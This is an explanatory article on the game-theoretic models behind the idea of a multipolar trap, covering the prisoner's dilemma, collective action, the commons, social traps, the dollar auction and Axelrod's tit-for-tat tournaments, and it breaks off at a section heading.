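# The prisoner's dilemma, collective action and social traps: the models behind the idea of a multipolar trap

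## What is the prisoner's dilemma, and how can sensible choices leave everyone worse off?

A multipolar trap is a situation in which competition drives several parties to an outcome that each likes less than one they could reach together. The parties need not be foolish or ill-meaning. Each may see where things are heading and still be unable to improve the outcome by acting alone. The term is fairly new, but the idea rests on four older bodies of work: the prisoner's dilemma, a game that two researchers devised in 1950; Mancur Olson's theory of collective action (1965); John Platt's social traps (1973); and Robert Axelrod's research in the 1980s on how cooperation evolves.

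The term "multipolar trap" owes much of its popularity to "Meditations on Moloch", a July 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Moloch is a god in the Hebrew Bible to whom worshippers supposedly sacrificed children, and Alexander took the figure from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, according to Language Log's *Moloch's bargain*. One of the essay's fourteen examples is the arms race. Alexander says large countries spend between 5 and 30 percent of their budgets on defence. In peacetime that money does nothing for schools or hospitals, but a country that stopped spending it would risk invasion by a neighbour that hadn't stopped. All the countries would be better off if none had an army, but no country can bring that about alone.

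Contributors to the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI safe, describe such a situation as a "bad Nash equilibrium". The term is easiest to understand through the smallest case. Liv Boeree, a former poker professional who has done much to popularise Alexander's idea, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that the simplest such trap is the prisoner's dilemma, played once by two people.

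### Two prisoners and four numbers

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the police hold two bank robbers, Tanya and Cinque, in separate cells. A prosecutor offers them the same deal. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the silent one serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with the promise of early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor firearms charge. Each cares much more about getting out than about what happens to the other, and each must decide before learning what the other has done.

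Game theorists call staying silent "cooperating" (with the other prisoner) and confessing "defecting". A player's four possible payoffs are T (the temptation), for defecting alone; R (the reward), for mutual cooperation; P (the punishment), for mutual defection; and S (the sucker's payoff), for cooperating alone. A prisoner's dilemma is any game in which T > R > P > S. The usual values are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, where higher is better. In each cell below, Tanya's payoff comes first.

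| | Cinque cooperates | Cinque defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tanya cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Tanya defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Cinque cooperates, Tanya gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Cinque defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. She should therefore defect in either case. A move that is better for a player whatever the others do is called a dominant strategy, and since the table is symmetric, defecting is dominant for Cinque too. The odds that Cinque will cooperate don't change Tanya's best choice. If she thinks the probability is *p*, she can expect 3*p* from cooperating and 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 + *p*, which is largest when she is certain that Cinque will cooperate. She can work this out from her own payoffs without knowing Cinque's.

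A Nash equilibrium is an outcome from which no player can gain by changing only its own move. The top-left cell, where both get 3, is not an equilibrium because either player could switch and get 5. The two unequal cells are not equilibria either, because the player with 0 could switch and get 1. In the bottom-right cell both defect and get 1, and a player who switched alone would get 0, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. It is a bad equilibrium because both players would prefer the top-left cell, where they get 3 instead of 1. No other cell in the table has an alternative that both players prefer.

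The argument depends only on the order of the payoffs, so 100, 3, 2 and 1 would work as well as 5, 3, 1 and 0. Some writers also require R to be at least the average of T and S. Otherwise, two players who met often could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating. The standard payoffs meet this condition, since 3 is more than 2.5.

The dilemma also arises without crime, in ordinary trade. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's second story, Bill has a blue cap and would rather have a red one, while Rose has a red cap and would rather have a blue one. Each can hand over their cap or keep it. Say each player values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3. If both hand over their caps, both get 3; if both keep them, both get 1. If only one hands over a cap, that player gets 0 and the other, who now has both caps, gets 4. These are the payoffs in the prisoners' table, with a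 4 in place of the 5. Any market has to overcome or avoid this dilemma.

If Tanya and Cinque meet beforehand and promise to stay silent, the promise alone does not solve the problem, because the payoffs stay the same. If Cinque keeps the promise, Tanya gets 5 by breaking hers, and if Cinque breaks it, she still does better by breaking hers too. An example from the Alignment Forum is scientists who lose more and more research time to writing grant applications but end up with no more grant money. If they all promised to cap the hours they spend on applications, each would still have a reason to exceed the cap.

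A promise to cooperate would help if breaking it carried a penalty. Suppose anyone who defects must pay a fine *F*. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 5 − *F*, which is worse than 3 once *F* is more than 2. Defecting against a defector yields 1 − *F*, which is worse than 0 once *F* is more than 1. Any fine above 2 therefore makes cooperation dominant, and if both players believe someone will collect it, neither has to pay. With a smaller fine, such as 1.5, each player would want to break the agreement only if the other kept it.

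Kindness might replace the fine. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a long reply to the essay, suggests that Alexander's gloomy conclusion depends on people being 100 percent selfish, and that 95 percent would be enough to change it. If the remaining 5 percent is the weight that a player gives to the other's payoff, the table does not support this. A player who gives it the weight *a* gets 3 + 3*a* from cooperating with a cooperator and 5 from exploiting one, so cooperating is better only if *a* exceeds two-thirds. At 0.05 the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. The trap also does not require selfish aims, since payoffs stand for whatever a player cares about. Two charities with different causes can fall into it just as two thieves can. Nintil's other objection, that people seldom face such a choice only once, is stronger, and the first experiment on the game ran into this problem.

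### A hundred rounds at RAND

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that had recruited mathematicians after the Second World War to study military strategy. They doubted that real people would settle on a Nash equilibrium when it paid so badly. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) reports that in January 1950 they had two subjects play the following game a hundred times in a row. The players could tell each other only their moves. Truth on the Market, an economics blog, names the subjects as Armen Alchian, an economist, and John Williams, a colleague at RAND. Payoffs are in pennies, with Alchian's first.

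| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alchian cooperates** | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Alchian defects** | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

Williams does better than Alchian whether both cooperate or both defect. But each player's own payoffs follow the order T > R > P > S, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. If both had defected throughout, Alchian would have ended with nothing and Williams with 50 cents. If both had cooperated throughout, Alchian would have ended with 50 cents and Williams with a dollar.

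The players ended up in between. According to Stanford's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, Player 1 cooperated 68 times and Player 2 cooperated 78 times. That tally doesn't name the players, but according to an account on Econlib (2013), the mathematician tried to cooperate first and Alchian took a long time to respond, which is consistent with Alchian being Player 1.

The number of rounds in which both players cooperated, *n*, can be calculated from Alchian's earnings. He gained half a penny in each of those rounds, lost a penny in each of the 68 − *n* rounds when he cooperated alone, and gained a penny in each of the 78 − *n* rounds when he defected alone. His total in pennies was therefore *n*/2 − (68 − *n*) + (78 − *n*), or *n*/2 + 10. Roth gives Alchian's earnings as 40 cents, so *n* is 60. Williams cooperated alone in 18 rounds, Alchian cooperated alone in 8, and both defected in 14.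 These figures also yield the 65 cents that Roth reports for Williams.

The notes the players kept during the game show them bargaining. Alchian at first expected both of them to defect, while Williams saw the value of cooperating and tried it first. After about ten rounds both were cooperating, but Alchian resented his smaller share and still defected now and then. Williams punished each defection by defecting in the next round. "He can't stand success," he wrote. They both cooperated in every round from 83 to 98. Alchian defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100, when neither could retaliate any more.

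Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against the view that people play Nash equilibria. They thought a split-the-difference rule explained the results better. In *Some Experimental Games*, Flood (1958) suggested that people who face the same game repeatedly start near an equilibrium and then look for a better one.

John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, read a draft and objected that the hundred rounds were not separate tests, because "the experiment really amounts to having the players play one large multimove game". A strategy in that larger game is a complete plan for how to respond to the other player's moves. Nash conceded that the only strict equilibrium is still to defect in every round. Both players will defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the second-to-last, and so on back to the first. But he argued that no one could be expected to reason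 through a hundred such steps, and that plans to cooperate until the other player defects come very close to an equilibrium. (They become a true one if nobody knows when the game will end.) If anything, Nash was surprised at how much money the two players had failed to win. He proposed a better test, which would rotate players among different opponents and tell them nothing about anyone's choices until the end. Flood and Dresher printed his comments in full and said that their own interpretation stood.

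Nash was right about the design. Alchian and Williams's play tells us almost nothing about how people behave in a single prisoner's dilemma, because they never played one, except perhaps in round 100, when both defected. The result does count against the equilibrium prediction for the long game, which was defection in every round, but it comes from one pair of colleagues playing for pennies. Howard Raiffa, who ran informal experiments on the same game at about the same time, also found that subjects did not reason backwards from the last round, whether or not they had had some instruction. In *Cooperation without Reputation* (1996), Cooper, DeJong and colleagues had people play both one-shot and repeated versions, and some cooperated even in the one-shot games, where no later round could reward them. The payoffs favour defection, but it is less certain that any given person will defect.

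Flood and Dresher's game did not involve prisoners. Albert Tucker, a Princeton mathematician and Nash's doctoral supervisor, saw the payoff table on Dresher's blackboard and made up the story about the two suspects for an audience of psychologists at Stanford. Many books also credit Tucker with the name, but his handout for the talk, dated May 1950, was titled "A Two-Person Dilemma", according to Rasmusen (2005). Editors added "prisoner's dilemma" to the heading when they reprinted the handout some thirty years later, which may be how the mistake arose. The earliest known use of the name in print is in a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. Raiffa never claimed to have discovered the problem, and remarked that economists had probably known long before 1950 that individually sound choices can add up to a poor result.

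### The same payoffs in a different order

Guerra-Pujol (2013), in *The Parable of the Prisoners*, counts 78 possible games between two players, one of which is the prisoner's dilemma. Two others matter here because they can look exactly like it from the outside, though they assign the same four payoffs differently.

| Game | T | R | P | S | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Both defect |
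| Stag hunt | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Both cooperate; both defect |
| Deadlock | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | Both defect |

In a stag hunt, R is the highest payoff, so R > T, but P is still greater than S. The name comes from a story in Rousseau in which two hunters can bring down a stag if both stay at their posts, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. Neither player is tempted to exploit a cooperator, because 5 is more than 3, but each risks being the only one to cooperate. A player who thinks the other will cooperate with probability *p* can expect 5*p* from cooperating and 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, from defecting, so cooperation is the better choice whenever *p* is above one-third. This threshold depends on the payoffs and rises as the loss from cooperating alone grows. Each player therefore needs some confidence that the other will cooperate and, because the other is making the same calculation,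 that the other is confident too.

Talking helps the hunters more than it helped the prisoners, because a hunter who believes the other's promise has every reason to keep their own. But a promise proves little about intentions, since a hunter who means to defect also gains if the other stays at the post, getting 3 instead of 1.

Some of what Alexander calls multipolar traps are closer to this game than to the prisoner's dilemma. The essay describes an imaginary country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and must join in killing anyone who refuses, objects or fails to enforce the rule. Everyone hates the rule but obeys it. If the whole country stopped on the same morning, no one would have any reason to start again, whereas two prisoners who had agreed to stay silent would both still want to confess.

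In Deadlock, defecting is dominant, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but both players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation (P is greater than R). They would turn down a binding agreement to cooperate. Deadlock therefore does not meet the definition of a multipolar trap, even if an onlooker dislikes the result.

Mutual defection is an equilibrium in all three games, so an observer who sees two parties defect cannot tell which game they are playing. If two governments both build missiles, each may want mutual disarmament but be tempted to cheat, each may be willing to disarm as soon as it trusts the other, or each may prefer that both have missiles. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how each government ranks the four outcomes, and governments have reasons to misreport their rankings.

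## Why do groups fail to act in their common interest, and what keeps them stuck?

In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, each player's choice matters a great deal to the other, but in a group of thousands, one member's choice may matter so little that nobody notices it. The economist Mancur Olson built a theory of groups on this difference. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that people who share an interest will not necessarily act together to further it, even when every member is rational, wants the same result and agrees on how to get it. Social scientists before him had commonly assumed that they would.

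Groups can fail to act in their common interest when the benefit they seek is a collective good, meaning that no member can be excluded from it once it exists. Examples include national defence and a tariff that raises the price for every producer in an industry. Members can free-ride by enjoying such a good without contributing to it. Olson pointed to taxation as evidence of how strong this temptation is. No major modern state has managed to fund itself through voluntary contributions, even though states can draw on patriotism, a common culture and the obvious usefulness of law and order.

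### Who will pay?

Suppose a good is worth *V* to the whole group and costs *K*, and one member gets a fraction *F* of the benefit. If that member pays the whole cost, its net gain is *F* × *V* − *K*, so it will provide the good alone only if *F* × *V* > *K*. If *V* is 100 and *K* is 30, for example, the member must get more than 30% of the benefit.

| Group | Value to the member with the largest share | What happens |
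|---|---|---|
| Three equal members | 33 | Any of them would gain 3 by paying alone |
| Ten equal members | 10 | Paying alone would lose 20, so nobody does |
| Ten members, one with a 40% share | 40 | The large member pays and gains 10 |

The ten equal members go without a good worth more than three times its cost. If each paid 3, each would be 7 better off, but each would rather keep the 3 and let the others pay.

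In the last group, the nine small members get 6.67 each and contribute nothing. The large member still has a larger net gain than any of them, but it bears all of the cost for 40 percent of the benefit. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he regretted the word's moral overtones. He thought the same logic could help explain why large countries bear a disproportionate share of the costs of NATO and the United Nations.

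The group of three is less secure than the table suggests. Each member would gain 3 by paying but 33 if someone else paid. This isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because a member who is sure that nobody else will pay should pay. But all three could hold out, each expecting another to give in. Olson conceded this but thought they were unlikely to keep making that mistake forever.

Even a group that gets a collective good usually gets too little of it. Suppose three equal members can build a flood wall at a cost of 10 per mile, and the first four miles are worth 60, 36, 24 and 12 to the group. Every mile is worth more than it costs, so the group should build all four. But each member gets only a third of each mile's value, or 20, 12, 8 and 4, so nobody would pay alone for more than the first two. Olson's remedy was to split the cost of each extra unit in the same proportions as its benefit. If each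 member paid 3.33 per mile, all three would want all four miles.

Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would provide the good alone. In an "intermediate" group no member would, but there are few enough members for each to notice whether the others contribute. Whether an intermediate group gets the good depends on how its members bargain. The leading AI companies are few enough to form a privileged or an intermediate group. In a "latent" group, one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference to anyone. Olson held that such a group gets nothing by voluntary action, because each member's share of the benefit is too small to make acting alone worthwhile, no handful of members gains enough to act for the rest, and larger groups are harder to organise.

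A latent group therefore needs what Olson called selective incentives, either penalties for members who don't contribute or rewards only for those who do. Among the ten equal members, any penalty above 3 would make it worthwhile for each to pay a tenth of the cost. Taxes and compulsory union membership work this way. An association can instead offer a members-only benefit, such as cheap insurance, and spend part of the dues on lobbying. Olson concluded that people join large lobbies for these side benefits, not for what the lobbies win from legislators.

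Whether a group wants more members depends on what it is trying to get. Firms that restrict output to keep their price up share a limited market, so each would like the others to leave the industry. But they need nearly all the remaining firms to take part, because a single firm that ignores the agreement can expand its output at the higher price and take the gain for itself. A firm can also exploit the need for its participation by demanding a large payment for joining. When the same firms lobby for a lower tax, they welcome newcomers, because one firm's benefit doesn't reduce another's and each new member spreads the cost. Olson called the higher price an "exclusive" collective good and the lower tax an "inclusive" one. Labour unions pursue both kinds, and some call for working-class solidarity while using apprenticeship rules to limit entry to their own trade.

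### Do larger groups do worse?

Olson's best-known conclusion was that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". This holds in the example above because the good's total value stayed at 100 while the membership rose from three to ten, so each member's share shrank. If each member valued the good at 33 however many others enjoyed it, as shipowners might value a lighthouse, its total value to ten members would be 330, and any one of them would still gain by paying 30. Olson saw this exception but thought it trivial in practice, because the goods that large groups want usually cost far more than any one member could gain.

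In *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001), Esteban and Ray found a more serious exception among groups that compete for a prize. In their model, each member chooses how much effort to give, and a group's chance of winning is its share of all groups' total effort. Members of larger groups each give less, as Olson expected. But the twentieth hour a week that someone gives to a campaign is a much greater burden than the first, so a large group can reach a given total with less burden overall by taking a few hours from many people. If the burden rises faster than the square of the effort, larger groups are more likely to win, even when the prize is money that the winners must divide.

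In one example, two groups compete for a sum of money, one group is eight times as large as the other, and each member's cost rises with the cube of their effort. In the model's equilibrium, each member of the larger group gives a quarter as much effort as each member of the smaller one. The larger group's total effort is therefore twice as great, and it wins two times in three. But if it wins, each member gets only an eighth of what a member of the smaller group would get from winning, so their expected prize money is a quarter as much. If all the winners can enjoy the prize in full, as with a new law, members of the larger group are both better off and more likely to win. In every case, members free-ride by giving less effort than would be best for their group.

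Experimenters usually test Olson's theory with the public goods game, a many-player game similar to the prisoner's dilemma. Ostrom (2000), in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*, describes a version in which a contribution of 10 units gives 5 units to every player, including the contributor. With ten players, each contribution produces 50 units in total but leaves the contributor 5 units worse off. If each player has 10 units and must give or keep them all, a lone defector gets T = 55, mutual cooperation gives each player R = 50, mutual defection gives each player P = 10, and a lone cooperator gets S = 5. Keeping the units is the dominant strategy, as defecting is in the two-player game.

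Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how people manage shared resources, listed results that experimenters had repeatedly found:

- People contribute 40 to 60 percent of their money in a single game or in the first round of a longer one.
- Contributions then fall, and in a final round that players know to be the last, more than 70 percent give nothing.
- Talking face to face raises contributions substantially, even in the last round and even though nobody can enforce a promise.
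- Many players will spend their own money to punish those who give less than average.

The prediction of zero contributions is therefore wrong at the start of these games and closer to the truth at the end. One reason may be that some players aren't in a prisoner's dilemma. In one experiment that Ostrom cites, 136 people played a two-person game once, with money payoffs that fit a prisoner's dilemma. Asked which outcome they preferred, 40 percent ranked mutual cooperation above exploiting a cooperator, and another 27 percent were indifferent. For that 40 percent, R > T, as in a stag hunt. Such preferences can weaken with experience. After 72 people had played twelve rounds with changing partners, many of whom defected, only 19 percent ranked mutual cooperation first.

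Experiments on group size conflict, largely because enlarging a group changes either each contributor's return or the total benefit of cooperating. In Ostrom's game the pot multiplies each contribution by five. If the multiplier stays at five while the group grows from ten to a hundred, a contributor gets back a twentieth of each contribution instead of half. If the contributor's return stays at half, the multiplier rises to fifty and cooperation becomes far more valuable. *Dilemma of Dilemmas* describes experiments by Yamagishi that kept the multiplier fixed in groups of 2 to 501. Cooperation fell as the groups grew, but mainly among groups of fewer than ten. When the individual return stays fixed instead, cooperation tends to rise with group size or stay the same. *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas* (2014) compared groups of four and forty in this way and found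 the larger groups more cooperative, though with only 62 and 66 participants playing for ten cents each. In a different many-player prisoner's dilemma, the same researchers found larger groups less cooperative.

*Public good provision by large groups* (Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues, 2019) presents the strongest evidence against Olson. In its experiments, groups of up to 100 people provided the good as well as small groups did, even though contributors got back almost nothing from their own contributions. But a laboratory group of 100 is still far smaller than an industry or a nation, and its members don't have to find one another or pay to organise.

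Small initial differences between groups may matter more than group size. In *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025), 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages played public goods games. Some groups settled into lasting high cooperation and others into lasting low cooperation. People who contribute when they expect others to can keep either pattern going.

### The tragedy of the commons

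Garrett Hardin's 1968 article "The Tragedy of the Commons" concerns a pasture open to everyone. Suppose ten herders share it, and an extra cow is worth 10 to its owner but does 20 in damage to the grazing, shared equally by all ten. The owner bears 2 of the damage and is 8 better off. If all ten add a cow, each gains 10, loses 20 and is 10 worse off. This is Olson's problem in reverse, since each herder gets all of the benefit and bears only a tenth of the damage. Hardin applied the idea to population growth and the use of natural resources.

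People usually proposed government control or private ownership, assuming that the herders could not solve the problem themselves. Ostrom replied that many real users had done so by making and enforcing rules about who may use the resource, when and how much. Their success is puzzling because rules are themselves a collective good, and each user would rather leave the work of making and enforcing them to others. Ostrom's explanation is that some people will cooperate if they expect most others to, and that some will punish those who don't, even when doing so leaves them worse off.

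She drew eight principles from cases that had lasted for generations. The rules make clear who may use the resource. They suit local conditions and match what people take out to what they put in, and most users have a say in changing them. The monitors are users or answer to them. Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply, the government accepts their right to organise, and large systems have several layers of organisation. A small first penalty may be smaller than the offender's gain, but it shows the offender that others are watching and reassures everyone else that cheats get caught.

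Field evidence supports some of this. A study of 48 irrigation systems in India, cited by Ostrom, found that canals were in worse repair where farmers thought a local elite had made the rules. Farmers reported frequent violations where a government agency allocated the water. These are correlations, and farmers who already trust one another may find it easier both to write rules and to maintain canals. Ostrom also acknowledges in *Reformulating the Commons* (2000) that some communities fail to prevent the ruin of their forests and fisheries.

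Olson's central point still holds: a shared interest does not by itself give anyone a sufficient reason to act. His account of why groups provide too little also holds. Ostrom's own evidence supports the need for selective incentives, since in every long-lived, user-organised commons she knew of, the users spent resources on watching and punishing one another. But large groups do not always do worse, and self-interest does not leave people unable to create such incentives for themselves.

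### Platt's traps and fences

Olson's group members know what they are doing and would do it again, but John Platt, a researcher at the University of Michigan, was interested in people who regret where their choices have led. *Social Traps* (1973) drew on B. F. Skinner's psychology, in which rewards make people more likely to repeat an action and punishments make them less likely to. Results that follow within seconds shape behaviour much more than results that arrive months later. A social trap arises when an immediate reward draws people into a later loss, or a personal reward draws them into a loss for the group. A "social fence" is the opposite, in which an immediate or personal disadvantage keeps people from doing something that would bring later benefits or benefit everyone.

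Platt sorted these situations into three classes, the first of which needs only one person. A smoker gets pleasure now and perhaps cancer decades later, while someone who finds it hard to save for old age faces a fence. Besides delay, ignorance can cause a trap, as when a fish swims into one without knowing that it can't get out. So can a fading reward, since a drug may become less pleasant with each use while the habit remains. None of these is a multipolar trap, because only one party is involved, but delay and ignorance can also make traps with many parties worse.

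In the second class, the group needs one "missing hero". Platt borrowed an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a mattress falls onto a two-lane road and holds up traffic for miles. The drivers at the back would gain most from moving it but don't know what is wrong. A driver who has reached it is about to get past and has almost nothing to gain by stopping. In Olson's terms, *V* is large, but the people who could act have an *F* close to zero. Platt's other example was the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which he said more than thirty neighbours watched without calling the police. Researchers later rejected that account, so it is not evidence for this kind of trap.

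Platt's third class covers situations in which individual gains add up to a collective loss. It includes Hardin's pasture and the prisoner's dilemma. Platt thought these losses came from too many people doing something harmless in itself. That explanation fits the pasture, but the prisoner's dilemma needs only two people.

Some traps also develop gradually. As people switch from trains to cars, the railway loses money and cuts its service, which drives away more passengers. Eventually everyone sits in traffic and wishes for the train, but no single driver can bring it back. Other traps are nested. An alcoholic's body craves drink, family and friends have settled into roles around the drinking, and bars and distillers profit from it. Platt thought nested traps were much harder to escape, because changing one layer leaves the others in place.

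### Selling a dollar for more than a dollar

The clearest example of escalation is a game that Martin Shubik published in *The Dollar Auction game* (1971). In Platt's version, an auctioneer offers a dollar to the highest bidder. Bidding starts at 5 cents, rises by 5 cents at a time and stops at $50. The two highest bidders must both pay what they bid, but only the higher one gets the dollar. Suppose Ann opens with 5 cents, Ben bids 10, and they go on taking turns.

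| Ben has just bid | Ann's last bid | If Ann stops | If Ann raises by 5 cents and Ben stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¢ | 5¢ | She loses 5¢ | She gains 85¢ |
| 50¢ | 45¢ | She loses 45¢ | She gains 45¢ |
| $1.00 | 95¢ | She loses 95¢ | She loses 5¢ |
| $2.00 | $1.95 | She loses $1.95 | She loses $1.05 |

The first turning point comes when Ben bids 50 cents. When Ann answers with 55, the two bids add up to $1.05, so the auctioneer is sure of a profit and the bidders are sure of a combined loss, though one of them can still come out ahead. The second turning point comes when Ben bids a dollar, because Ann can then no longer come out ahead. She loses 95 cents if she stops, but only 5 cents if she bids $1.05 and wins. If she bids, Ben faces the same choice, and he loses a dollar if he stops.

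Each raise adds 10 cents to what Ann has already bid. If Ben then stops, she is 90 cents better off than if she had stopped instead of raising. If he raises again and she gives up, she is 10 cents worse off. One more bid therefore looks worthwhile whenever she thinks Ben's chance of stopping is above one in ten, and this calculation is the same whether the bidding has reached 50 cents or $10. Unlike the prisoner's dilemma, the game has no dominant strategy, because Ann should stop at once if she knows that Ben never will.

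Platt knew of only one test, in which players with play money took the bidding to $4. The game does not force rational players to overpay. According to Singapore Management University's *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* (2017), no equilibrium brings the auctioneer more on average than the prize is worth, contrary to Shubik's conjecture. Bidders who regularly overpay are probably failing to look ahead, which is closer to Platt's explanation than to Olson's. Platt saw the same pattern in the US-Soviet arms race, with raises of $10 billion instead of a nickel.

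### Ways out

Ann and Ben could escape early by making a deal. If they stopped at 20 and 25 cents, they would pay 45 cents for the dollar and could split the remaining 55. Platt compared the treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere to such a bargain. His general list has six ways out:

1. Bring the later result forward. Some programmes for giving up smoking wrap each cigarette in foul-smelling tape.
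2. Add a reward or penalty, such as a tax on pollution.
3. Change the later result itself, as penicillin did for syphilis.
4. Reward a different action that competes with the harmful one. A student might earn a treat for studying instead of playing cards.
5. Get help from outside. A bank can hold a customer's Christmas savings so that they don't spend them.
6. Set up an authority over everyone involved, such as a commission that limits how many fish each person may catch.

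Platt thought Hardin had made the herders "a good deal more stupid than they actually were", since societies have long rationed scarce things with tickets, licences and quotas. But an authority to enforce such limits is also a collective good, which someone has to create and give power. The international whaling commission of Platt's day could not restrain the Soviet and Japanese fleets. Platt suggested that an authority might be easier to set up among many competitors than among two or three, because the rest could outweigh one powerful objector. Olson's theory implies the opposite, since organising gets harder as numbers grow, and Platt offered no evidence to settle the question.

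Outside control can also weaken the cooperation it is supposed to protect. In an experiment Ostrom describes, some groups played a prisoner's dilemma under an imposed scheme that made cooperating more profitable than defecting, while others played the ordinary game. The groups under the scheme earned more while it lasted. When all the groups then played the ordinary game, those that had never had the scheme cooperated more, especially if they had been able to talk face to face.

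## When does cooperation arise without anyone to enforce it?

In the long-lived commons that Ostrom studied, users watched and punished one another. Cooperation can also last without monitors or fines if the same people keep meeting and each can answer a defection with one of their own. Hofstadter (1983), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, describes a buyer and a dealer who never see each other but swap bags in a forest once a month. Either can leave an empty bag. A single swap is a prisoner's dilemma, but if they expect to keep swapping for years, whoever leaves an empty bag this month risks getting empty bags from then on.

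That threat disappears if both know that the swaps end in December. By the reasoning that Nash applied to the hundred-round experiment, both bags will be empty in December, therefore also in November, and so on back to January. Game theorists call this argument backward induction.

The argument assumes that each player is certain the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. It also assumes that each will keep expecting an empty bag from someone who has left a full one eleven times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that a little doubt is enough to change the result. If a player thinks the other may be copying whatever the player did last time, both can rationally cooperate until close to the end. Other equilibria with much less cooperation are still possible.

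### How likely must another round be?

Backward induction cannot start if no round is certain to be the last. Let *w*, the continuation probability, be the chance that each round is followed by another. Axelrod (2000) calls the prospect of further rounds "the shadow of the future". The mathematics is the same if the game is sure to continue but players value each round's payoff at *w* times the one before.

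Suppose one player follows a strategy called grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting forever. If the other player always cooperates, they can expect *R* + *wR* + *w*²*R* and so on, which adds up to *R*/(1 − *w*). If they defect at once, they get *T* now and *P* in every later round, or *T* + *wP*/(1 − *w*). Multiplying both totals by 1 − *w* shows that cooperation is at least as good when

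*R* ≥ (1 − *w*)*T* + *wP*, or *w* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, *w* must be at least 2/4, or one-half.

A milder strategy, tit for tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Defecting against it forever brings the same total as defecting against grim trigger, so *w* must again be at least one-half. But a player can also defect once and then make peace by cooperating while tit for tat retaliates. Over those two rounds the player gets *T* + *wS* instead of *R* + *wR*. Preventing this requires

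*w* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*),

which is two-thirds with the usual payoffs. If *w* is 0.6, for example, always cooperating with a tit-for-tat player is worth 7.5 and always defecting is worth 6.5, but defecting in every other round is worth 7.8. A *w* of two-thirds is not very demanding, since it means that players can expect an average of two more rounds after the present one.

The same threats can sustain much less attractive arrangements. In an example from the essay *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, Alice cooperates only two-thirds of the time, while Bob always cooperates because if he ever defects, she will never cooperate again. With the usual payoffs, Alice averages 3.67 a round and Bob 2. If *w* is high enough, Bob will accept this, since defecting would leave him with 1 a round from then on. According to the folk theorem, when the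 future matters enough, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium if it gives each player more than they could guarantee themselves by defecting. Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, so repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

### Axelrod's tournaments

With so many equilibria, a player could not work out what to do from theory alone. In 1979 Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, looked for an answer by inviting experts on the game to enter computer programs in a competition. He received fourteen and added one called RANDOM that cooperated half the time. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself. Two programs that always cooperated would score 600 each, and two that always defected would score 200 each.

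Tit for tat, the shortest program entered, won the tournament. It was submitted by Anatol Rapoport, a psychologist at the University of Toronto. It averaged 504 points a match to the runner-up's 500, according to the scores in Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (by a different Rapoport). The top eight places all went to "nice" programs, Axelrod's term for those that are never the first to defect. All eight averaged at least 472 points, while the best of the others averaged 401.

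A program called JOSS shows how the others lost points. It played like tit for tat, except that it had a 10 percent chance of defecting after the other player cooperated. When it did this to tit for tat, tit for tat defected in the next round, JOSS defected in the round after that, and the two kept taking turns defecting. Eventually JOSS made another surprise defection, and from then on both programs defected in every round. Their match ended with 230 points for JOSS and 225 for tit for tat, when each could have had 600.

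Axelrod then held a second, larger tournament. He sent every entrant a full analysis of the first, including descriptions of programs that would have won it. He received 62 entries from six countries and again added RANDOM. Players no longer knew when a match would end. Under the rules, each move had a 0.00346 chance of being the last, so *w* was about 0.997, far above the two-thirds that tit for tat requires. In practice, Axelrod drew five match lengths in advance, averaging 151 moves, and used them for every pair.

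Rapoport submitted tit for tat to the second tournament and won again. Tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament but came 24th in the second. Some entrants had concluded from Axelrod's analysis that they should be forgiving, and others that they should exploit forgiving players. All but one of the top fifteen programs were nice, meaning they were never the first to defect, compared with only one of the bottom fifteen.

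Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to four traits: it never defects first, retaliates at once, forgives as soon as the other player cooperates again, and is clear enough for others to understand. He also advised players not to envy their opponents. Tit for tat can never outscore the other player in a match, but it won both tournaments because it and most of its opponents scored well together.

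### How can cooperators get started among defectors?

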